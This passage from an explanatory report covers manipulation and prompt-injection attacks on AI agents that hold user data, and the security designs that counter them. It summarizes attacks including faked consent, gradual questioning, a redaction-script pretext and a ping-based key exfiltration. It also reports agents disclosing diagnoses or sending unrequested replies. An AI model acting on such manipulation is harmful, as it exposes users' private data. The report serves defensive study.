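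In travel planning, the share of attempts to extract user data that succeeded ranged from 27.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5% for GPT-5. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more because they use more of the user's data to personalize the plan. However, the link between capability and leakage is loose. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95.2% of the required parts of the plan, close to GPT-5's 96.6%, yet only 55.8% of the attempts against it succeeded. The difference in plan completeness therefore doesn't explain most of GPT-5's additional leakage.

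The researchers also sorted the data by how closely it related to the task. These are the success rates against Claude Sonnet 4:

| Kind of data | Example from a home purchase | Insurance | Real estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in general terms | The need for a guest room, but not who visits and how often | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Related but unnecessary | Plans for retirement | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| Unrelated | A relative's job title and employer | 57.7% | 71.7% |

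In the top row, the assistant failed to generalize the record, meaning to share a less detailed version of it. It was right to mention the guest room, but it also passed on the relatives' travel habits. A rule that only permits or forbids each record could not have produced the less detailed version. The requests usually came two or three turns into the conversation, once the two agents had made some progress together.

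A patient third party may never need the agent to state the protected fact. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, count a leak as implicit when the conversation lets an outsider infer the fact with confidence. An agent that mentions a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and regular psychotherapy has revealed a diagnosis of depression without naming it. Formally, the attacker aims for a turn t at which its belief in some value v of the protected fact has risen by at least a threshold α:

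Pr(v | conversation up to turn t) − Pr(v | before the conversation) ≥ α

To measure this, Das and colleagues had the attacking model guess the fact several times from altered versions of the transcript. They counted a leak if a correct guess came up often enough. The attacker planned its questions in advance and revised the plan after every answer. It obtained protected facts in up to 75% of conversations. The risk per turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges, so tests that stop after a single question will miss most of these leaks.

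### How manipulation differs from prompt injection

Unlike a typical prompt injection, the tactics above mostly leave the agent's instructions alone and change what it believes about the situation.

| Tactic | What the agent gets wrong | Difference from prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency or authority | Why the data is needed | The agent keeps its original task and receives a reason to share |
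| Faked consent | Who gave permission | The agent obeys its own consent rule on the basis of false evidence |
| Shared work | What kind of task it is doing | The third party openly proposes a normal activity |
| Omission | What its action reveals | The harmful output is a harmless-looking edit |
| Split channels | Which messages belong together | Each message is an ordinary request, though one sits in a document as an injection would |
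| Gradual questioning | How much the answers add up to | No single message asks for much |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether injection detectors flag false claims. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had authorization to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors received only the emails, not what the user had authorized, so they could not determine whether a claim was true. The same is true of any filter that reads only incoming text.

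A model that resists injections can still send replies its user did not request. SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, sent no emails in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. But when a user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed prior authorization, SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. The false claim added only three or four percentage points to each figure. Without it, SecAlign still replied 85.1% of the time and the original Llama 49.8%.

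Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would extend the term "prompt injection" to cover all of this. They point out that a classic injection disguised as a system message is also a lie about context, since it misstates who is speaking. The narrower usage still helps in choosing a defense. An agent can safely ignore commands in a restaurant review, but not everything a third party tells it about the situation, some of which will be true and necessary for the task.

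### On live accounts

Zhang and Yang tried the faked-consent attack on a released product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. An agent running on GPT-5.1 had access to a live Outlook account, and the attacker wanted another person's mental health diagnosis. In three of five trials, the agent accepted obviously spoofed messages as consent and disclosed the diagnosis. In the other two, it flagged the consent as suspicious. This result is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, but it shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, on a newer model and through a real email interface.

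Shim and colleagues ran the omission attack on live Gmail and Notion accounts that they had filled with fictional data. The attack succeeded for 34.7% of items and in 48% of runs, even though the agent was using Microsoft's PrivacyChecker prompt for protection. PrivacyChecker used language from the attacker's page to classify the edits as coordination of medical treatment, and approved them. Researchers staged both tests, so neither shows how often real third parties attempt such attacks.

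## Can training alone withstand a determined manipulator?

The experiments on live accounts covered only a few models and attacks. Larger tests have now measured how often attacks succeed against well-trained models. Most of these tests concern prompt injection, which is easy to score because the agent either carries out the planted command or doesn't.

### The fall in measured attack success

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack leading models with planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the contest behind its current benchmark, a joint effort with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark's September 2026 version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks are designed to make the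 agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data, destroying data or making a payment, so the results combine data theft with other harms.

The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within one attempt and within 15.

| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
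| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

These rates are far below those of a year earlier. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single attempt and 33.6% for ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rival models of the time had rates as high as 92%. Models have clearly improved, but the attacks were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

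The Claude results are probably due mostly to training, because Gray Swan tested the models for Anthropic without safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection. Other classifiers were active and passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both models.

Still, an attack success rate depends on both the model and the set of attacks. Opus 5's single-attempt rate doubled between July and September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model work better on it. The remaining models faced only attacks developed against other models.

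Attack success rates also depend on how the agent gets its information. Within 15 attempts, attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it worked through ordinary tools, but they succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. An agent that books tables by clicking through restaurant websites is closer to the second case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had low failure rates against attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

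Other developers have also made progress. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

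A public challenge also supports the case for training. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a file of secrets and a prompt forbidding it to reveal them. All 6,000 attempts to extract the secrets failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance would be about 0.05%. Willison considers the labs' training effective but still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

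### Training against an opponent who probes

To protect its user, an agent must do more than resist planted commands. *Loyal Agents* deals with ordinary conversation, such as a landlord asking how flexible a tenant is on price, where an honest, helpful answer weakens the tenant's position. In one of its rental negotiations, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints.

The researchers trained small models with an opponent in the loop. The opponent cannot see the user's private record. It reads the agent's reply and writes down whatever private facts it can infer, and a judge compares these inferences with the protected facts. Each fact has a severity weight from 1 to 3, and leakage, L, is the weighted share that the opponent can recover. With U as the agent's progress on the task, from 0 to 1:

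reward = U − 0.5 × L

Suppose a tenant's budget has weight 3 and their moving deadline has weight 2. A reply that reveals only the budget has a leakage of 3/5, so even with perfect progress it earns 0.7 instead of 1. The penalty is fairly mild, since an agent that made full progress while revealing everything would still earn 0.5, more than one that revealed nothing and made a third of the progress.

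| Model | Leakage before | After | Task progress before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |

Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-4B without the opponent's inferences, scoring its replies directly against the list of protected facts instead, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. The trained agents did not achieve their results by lying more, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, about as often as before training.

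This is strong evidence that training can teach discretion under questioning, but the researchers kept the opponent fixed throughout training, so it never learned from its failures. Against a different opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Llama and Qwen models kept 82% to 87% of their gains, though Haiku had not searched for their weaknesses either. The results also measure leakage in a single reply, so they don't show how much the agents would leak over 20 exchanges. On an outside benchmark of loyalty, Qwen3-4B's rate of leak failures fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%, although other failures fell much further.

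### Attackers who learn from failure

Security researchers distinguish static attacks, which come from a fixed list, from adaptive ones, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defense responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading static tests can be. The researchers tested 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success near zero. They tailored their attacks to each defense, using methods that included reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 people. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the defenses. For two that relied on careful prompting, it rose from about 1% under static attacks to more than 95%.

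The defenses and models in that study are now old, but adaptive attacks still do much better than static ones. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five open models to behave the same way with and without an injected instruction in their input. An adaptive attacker succeeded against the untrained models nearly every time. Training reduced its success rate against GPT-OSS-20B to 37.0%. Gemma-4-E4B resisted almost all static attacks after training, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded against it.

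Anthropic's results show the same gap. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, 0.3% of coding attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it 200 times per scenario against newer ones. With extended reasoning on, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, 27 against Opus 5 and 7 against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1, the most robust model on the fixed benchmark, was thus the least robust of the three against Shade. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact scenario or get 200 attempts.

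Software is also now better than people at attacking models. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The public's failure to win a contest is therefore less reassuring than it once was. Kurakin and colleagues note that developers can also use GPT-Red for defense, by having it attack a model while the model learns to resist.

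Kurakin and colleagues built an even stronger attacker from 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes, see one another's best attempts and receive a score for near misses. Each can query the target model 20 times per scenario, or 320 times in total. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker uses text in the booking tool's reply to try to make the target model record a made-up blood pressure and heart rate. The attack counts only if the target model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

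The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model held out against the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Held out for 150 queries | Held out for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The researchers deliberately chose harmless target actions to test whether a model ignores planted instructions, not whether it recognizes danger, so these figures do not measure data leaks. A model that records a false heart rate may still refuse to email bank details. The researchers also turned off Gemini's outer defenses against prompt injection. The results still matter for security because a series of harmless actions can add up to a harmful one.

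Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by weaker Gemini models for 150 queries in every scenario. Its apparent robustness depended on the attacker, and attackers will improve as models do. One advantage of the strongest attacker was its skill at making the unwanted action look like a step the user's task required. A successful injection that Nasr and colleagues found likewise presented the malicious steps as prerequisites for the user's request. Both resemble a restaurant's claim that it needs a guest's medications to complete a booking.

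Despite this resemblance, a model that resists injection may not resist persuasion. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and that model was the most robust to injection on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Such a claim is often a more natural tactic than injection for a third party who wants a user's records.

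### Nine defenses and three secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how long defenses last under sustained attack. The target was a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three secrets in its prompt, such as an access token. A second copy of the model attacked it through the chat, sending ten messages per round and building on whatever had worked best. In one case, the attacker got almost all of the secret information by asking for a script to check whether redaction worked and saying that the script needed the real secrets for comparison.

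The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the bot's name and fragments of its instructions. The table gives the round in which a defense first allowed a leak scoring 0.9 or more.

| Defense | Round of near-total leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
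| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |
| Filter on outgoing text | None in 500 |
| All of the above plus the filter | None in 500 |

The ninth configuration had no defense and failed within 10 rounds. Short tests did little to predict these failures, because scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke and that only the filter held. The filter blocks any reply that contains text from the prompt, and the researchers found no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. But they also detected leaks by searching for exact text, so both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter. A diagnosis is also much harder to filter than an access token, because a message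 can convey it in many ways.

The conclusion also doesn't account for how well the combination without the filter did. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret. The test therefore shows that each of these defenses is weak alone, but gives less clear evidence about several together. It also provides little evidence about training, because the researchers varied the prompts and filters, not the model's training. They work partly for Swept AI, which sells security testing of this kind.

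### How repeated attempts add up

A low chance of success per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this formula with measured results.

| Model and test | p | n | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
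| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Shade | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77.5% |

The formula overestimates every time because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one. Suppose that a fifth of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 15.5% chance of success per attempt, and that the rest are immune. The average chance per attempt is then 3.1%, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the attacker will succeed in 92% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 18% of all scenarios. This is close to the measured 20.0%, while the formula gives 38%. Attacks also resemble one another, so a model that ignores one forged system message will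 probably ignore the next.

An attacker who learns from earlier queries can succeed more often than a constant chance per query would predict. The swarm of agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. A constant chance would imply about 26% within 320 queries, but the measured figure was 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly luck, but it would also be expected if later queries built on earlier ones.

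Real conditions can differ from both calculations. A restaurant may get one conversation with an agent, while a data broker could approach thousands of agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every message works once in a thousand attempts, or that one message in a thousand works every time. If one message always works, an attacker who can test messages on the same model may find it and use it on everyone.

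### Can a judge be a boundary if the attacker writes part of its input?

Deep and colleagues argue that a model under attack cannot also be the component that enforces the defense. Spelled out and applied to any model that judges whether data may go out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A security boundary has to hold against anything an attacker can send, however unusual.
2. The judge's decision depends on the text it reads, and the third party writes some of that text.
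3. The third party can vary its text and learn from the results.
4. Nobody can currently show that no text will produce the wrong decision.
5. A determined third party may therefore obtain the decision it wants, so the judge is not a boundary.

The argument holds a boundary to a demanding standard, though one that is normal in computer security. Nasr and colleagues call a defense robust if the strongest attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. Few physical locks would meet that standard, and people still find them useful. The conclusion is that a judge cannot guarantee protection, though it could still prevent most disclosures.

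It is hard to keep the third party from influencing the judge. A developer could show the judge only the agent's draft message and hide the conversation, but the agent may repeat the restaurant's cover story in the draft. Using a separate model doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic uses probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions, and they reduced Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 from 31 of 40 scenarios to 18. The probes are useful, but they don't guarantee protection.

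Developers can make repeated attempts harder, for example by ending a conversation after several suspicious requests. This does not stop an attacker who rehearses on another copy of the model.

Researchers have kept finding attacks on models that had looked secure, and a language model does not strictly separate instructions from data. Both facts support the claim that nobody can rule out a text that would manipulate the model, though they do not prove that every future model will have such weaknesses. A developer who wants to call a judge a boundary would still need positive evidence that it has none, and a low attack success rate on a benchmark does not provide that.

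Human staff can be manipulated too. Banks trust employees with customer data even though some fall for scams, which shows that a fallible judge can be worth having. But banks also limit which accounts each employee can open and require a second person to approve large transfers. And when agents share a model, attackers may be able to practice on an exact copy or deceive a thousand agents with one text, which they can't do with employees. The comparison therefore supports using models as judges within limits that a persuasive message cannot change.

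Another objection, which is right in many cases, is that a low enough rate of successful attacks may suffice for data of little value. If a successful attack reveals only that the user prefers a window table, a 1% chance of success doesn't justify building an elaborate system, and few attackers would spend 320 queries on it. With bank details or a diagnosis, the attacker gains more and the user loses more. Although the user can replace a bank card, they can't make a diagnosis secret again. An attacker can also infer a sensitive fact from several minor ones.

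Manipulation may not be the main cause of leaks of low-stakes data, since Guo and colleagues found that agents often disclose personal preferences with no attacker present.

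## What do access control and information-flow security offer?

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have looked for ways to run programs they do not trust alongside data they need to protect. Access control determines who may read or change each piece of data. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and checks them before any data leaves the system. Both enforce limits without relying on the program's judgment, and designers of agent systems use ideas from both.

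### Least privilege and complete mediation

Least privilege, one of eight design principles proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), gives each program and user only the privileges that the job requires. In one example, an airline's reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings, but only a boarding clerk can print the passenger list. If the police ask the reservation clerk for the list, the request has to go to someone more senior. By the same principle, an agent that books a table would get the user's name, phone number and allergies but no bank details, so the restaurant couldn't talk it into revealing them.

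Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. If an agent passed a check last week to read the user's medication list and renew a prescription, it should have to pass a new check to read the list tonight.

They also recommend denying access by default, because people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses access but may not notice when it wrongly grants it. This reasoning is weaker for agents, whose wrongful refusals can also go unnoticed. If an agent ordering a meal withholds the user's peanut allergy, the kitchen has no way to tell that information is missing.

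Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent's task is stated in ordinary language and can change along the way. A person or a component has to work out the smallest sufficient set of permissions for each task.

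### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some of them were malicious. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This component compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user is authorized to do. It has to meet three requirements:

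1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that restriction when most parts of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely.

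Anderson also explains why testing cannot replace analysis. Organizations hired "tiger teams" to break into their systems, and every known team had succeeded. If a team had failed, its client still would not have known whether the system was secure. Likewise, a low attack success rate does not show that a language model is secure. A model with billions of parameters is also too large to inspect in full, unlike a rule that compares a recipient with a list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and puts the monitor outside it, for example in the software that passes on its tool calls.

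Persistence helps an attacker much less against a simple rule than against a model. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that someone guessing a four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities to try. They note that no such calculation is possible for many protection mechanisms, because systematic attempts may never defeat them. The attacker has to find a mistake in the implementation or wait for the hardware to fail. A swarm of agents improved its chances against Gemini 4 Argon over 320 queries, but a correctly written gate would refuse every one of 320 requests for bank details.

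Real gates contain mistakes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before it ran many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers had exempted the network command "ping". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. When the computer tried to look up that address, it sent the keys to the attacker's server. Developers could fix this hole by changing one rule.

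### The confused deputy

A monitor that works perfectly can still approve a request it should refuse when a program acts for more than one party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

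The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not indicate which one it was using.

An agent can become a deputy of this kind. The restaurant cannot read the user's data store, but it can ask the agent for the user's medications, and the agent can look them up. A monitor that checks only whether the agent may read the store will approve the lookup.

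Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name, but the check would have had to cover every sensitive file, including those created later. He preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics. For the booking, the user could give the agent capabilities for only the name, phone number and allergies, so the agent could use nothing else to answer the restaurant.

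The compiler's failure involved no persuasion. According to Hardy, its code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the extra permission. An agent can likewise become unsafe when its user connects a new account, even if the model stays the same.

### What happens after the data is read

Access control can let an agent read data and message a recipient without checking whether that recipient should get the data. An agent allowed to read a user's medication list to email a doctor, and to message a restaurant to book a table, can pass every access check and still send the restaurant the list.

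Saltzer and Schroeder knew about this gap. Their example is a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but shouldn't pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They called controls of this kind "putting strings on information" and found that few computer systems had them. The gap remains common in agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven real attacks and classifies all of them as failures to control information flow, but only three as failures of complete mediation.

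The best-known early remedy is the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s for military computers. Its first rule, "no read up", prevents a program from reading data above its user's clearance. Its second, "no write down", prevents a program working with secret data from writing to a less secret file. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains the second rule. A program that can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy secrets into it, and the system's labels would then no longer show where the secrets are. The system therefore forbids a program from having both kinds of access at once, whether or not it would copy anything.

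The original rule assumed that no program could be trusted to keep information of different levels apart. Bell then relaxed it to exempt trusted programs, provided someone demonstrates that they will not leak information between levels. Relying on trained discretion amounts to giving a language model this exemption without demonstrating that it will not leak.

### A lattice of labels

Military labels combine a level, such as confidential or secret, with a set of categories, such as nuclear or NATO. A person cleared for secret nuclear documents can't necessarily read secret NATO ones, and vice versa, so neither label ranks above the other.

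In 1976, Dorothy Denning described the general structure behind such labels, and Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, presents Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation of the field. The labels form a lattice. Some pairs have an order, written a ⊑ b, which means that data labeled a may flow to a place labeled b. Every pair also has a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z from x and y, then:

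label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two military labels has the higher of their levels and all the categories from both. A report that draws on a secret nuclear document and a confidential NATO document is therefore labeled secret, with the nuclear and NATO categories.

Levels do not suit personal data well, because a doctor does not rank above or below a restaurant. A label can instead list the people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists, since only someone who may read both pieces of data may read something made from both. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels in a system for agents.

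Take a user whose agent knows about a peanut allergy and a diagnosis of depression:

readers(allergy) = {user, restaurant}

readers(diagnosis) = {user, doctor}

The agent writes one sentence that mentions both:

readers(sentence) = {user, restaurant} ∩ {user, doctor} = {user}

Before sending a message, the system checks that every recipient is on the message's list of readers. The table also includes the time of the booking, which all three are allowed to know.

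| Content of the message | Readers | Restaurant may receive it | Doctor may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | {user, restaurant, doctor} | Yes | Yes |
| Time and allergy | {user, restaurant} | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis | {user, doctor} | No | Yes |
| Allergy and diagnosis | {user} | No | No |

Information-flow control enforces the labels it receives but doesn't check whether they are sensible. For example, it keeps a user's diagnosis from a restaurant, even if the restaurant gives a persuasive reason for wanting it. But if whoever labeled the user's allergy forgot to include their doctor, it also keeps the allergy from the doctor, who ought to know about it.

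Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced reader sets with owners in their decentralized label model of 1997. Each owner of a piece of data attaches a separate list of readers, whereas in a military system a central authority sets the labels. Only someone on every list may read the data. Suppose the diagnosis is in a letter from a clinic. The user's list allows the user, the doctor and an insurer, while the clinic's list allows the clinic, the user and the doctor, so only the user and the doctor can read the letter. The user can change their own list at any time but can't override the clinic's, so they can't give the insurer access.

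### Noninterference and implicit flows

Researchers needed a precise statement of what it means for a system not to leak. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied one in 1982 with noninterference, which requires that changing the secret inputs never changes what an observer sees. For a simple program with an ordinary input p, and for any two secrets s₁ and s₂:

output(p, s₁) = output(p, s₂)

Here, "output" means everything the observer can see. If the observer is the restaurant, the secrets are all the data the restaurant is not allowed to read. SelfCI, the training method with two teachers, is designed for nearly the same equality, but training brings a model closer to it only on average, whereas noninterference has to hold for every input.

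The definition also covers leaks in which nobody copies the secret. Consider a booking program with two lines:

if diagnosis = "depression", then request = "a quiet corner"

otherwise, request = "any table"

The request doesn't contain the diagnosis, but a restaurant that knows the program can infer the diagnosis from it. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret determines what the program does and the program's action reveals it. An explicit flow would copy the diagnosis into the request. The omission attack by Shim and colleagues exploits an implicit flow, because the attacker wrote every statement on the list and the agent's knowledge determines which ones remain.

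To catch implicit flows, an analysis adds the label of the condition to everything that depends on the outcome. The request above then has the readers {user, doctor}, and the system will not send it to the restaurant. The analysis must also cover the line that doesn't run. If a program first sets the request to "any table" and changes it only for depressed guests, then "any table" reveals that a guest is not depressed, even though no line that depends on the diagnosis set the request. An analysis of the program's text will find this leak, which a monitor that watches only the lines that run can miss.

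Some channels, such as timing, are harder to close. A program may take longer to answer when a secret has a certain value, and the delay reveals the secret to anyone who can time the response. Noninterference rules this out only if its definition counts timing as part of the output, and many analyses leave it out.

### Declassification

Almost no useful program satisfies strict noninterference. A login page that replies "wrong password" reveals something about the password because it rules out one guess. Practical systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate, controlled exception that releases labeled data to a recipient the label would exclude. In the example above, the user could declassify the sentence about the allergy and the diagnosis for the doctor, changing its readers from {user} to {user, doctor}. In Myers and Liskov's model, each owner can make exceptions only to their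 own list of readers.

Attackers can try to exploit any exception. If the agent can declassify data whenever it judges a release appropriate, a restaurant with a good cover story can obtain the diagnosis just as it could without labels. Steve Zdancewic and Myers addressed this in 2001 with robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches it.

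To enforce the condition, a system also labels data by its source. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both is untrusted. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting policy for agents, under which data may go to an unauthorized reader only if the decision to send it did not depend on untrusted input. For example, the agent may tell a restaurant about the user's depression if the user asked it to before it read anything from outside, but not if the idea came from the restaurant's message.

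This rule prevents context hijacking by ignoring what the third party claims, so it also blocks requests based on truthful claims. A new specialist who writes to ask for the user's medication list will have to wait until the user acts. The rule also doesn't ensure that the user decides well, because a restaurant can tell its cover story to the user too.

### Label accumulation

Joins can only make labels more restrictive, so as a program reads more data, fewer people may receive its output, until eventually hardly anyone may. Suppose that each record an agent reads has an independent 90% chance of listing the restaurant as a reader. After 20 records, the chance that the agent may still write to the restaurant is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, even if its message uses none of those records.

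ADEPT-50, one of the first systems with automatic labels, already had the problem of overclassification. This shared computer system from the late 1960s, with several installations in the Pentagon, gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user's job had read since login. If someone opened a secret file in the morning and then typed up a lunch menu, the system would label the menu secret. Saltzer and Schroeder cite ADEPT-50 as a rare example of "strings on information", meaning controls that still apply after information has been released. Users could have these files downgraded by hand, but when downgrading becomes routine, mistakes and deliberate leaks are harder to spot.

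Label accumulation is the classic technical explanation for why people rarely use such systems outside the military, but cost was also a factor. The US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars between about 1980 and 2005 on research into multilevel security, the military version of these ideas. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) attributes the lack of commercial products to high development costs and the small number of customers. The systems also tended to be slow or awkward to use. Few people think in terms of reader sets, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language.

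### When the program is a language model

Careful analysis can limit label accumulation in an ordinary program. Suppose a booking program builds its message from a fixed sentence, the time and the allergy. Analyzing its source code shows that the diagnosis doesn't affect the message, even if the program also reads the diagnosis to write to the doctor. The message has the readers {user, restaurant}, so the restaurant may receive it.

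A language model has no such lines to inspect, and nobody can currently trace which text in the context window influenced which word of its output. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a cautious default, in which a model's output takes the join of the labels on all its input. The paper calls this a conservative over-approximation and notes that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive. Once the allergy and the diagnosis are both in the context window, even "a table for two at eight, please" has the readers {user}, so the agent can't book the table.

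The rule has a purpose, even though it looks absurd for that message. The agent may have chosen eight o'clock because the user sees a therapist at seven, and the wording doesn't show whether that was the reason. Checking the message for the word "depression" wouldn't settle the question, as the quiet corner example shows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating influences inside a model as an open research problem.

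A developer could get around the problem by running the model again without the diagnosis and sending the second message. The diagnosis could not have influenced that message, so the message would not need the diagnosis's label. But the first run would then be unnecessary, because the developer could have kept the diagnosis out of the context window from the start.

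## How does keeping data away from the model work?

A model cannot disclose data it has never held. Several designs therefore select which data the agent receives before it interacts with a third party, so that even successful manipulation can expose little. Depending on the design, a language model, learned rules, the user or a written policy determines the selection.

### AirGapAgent

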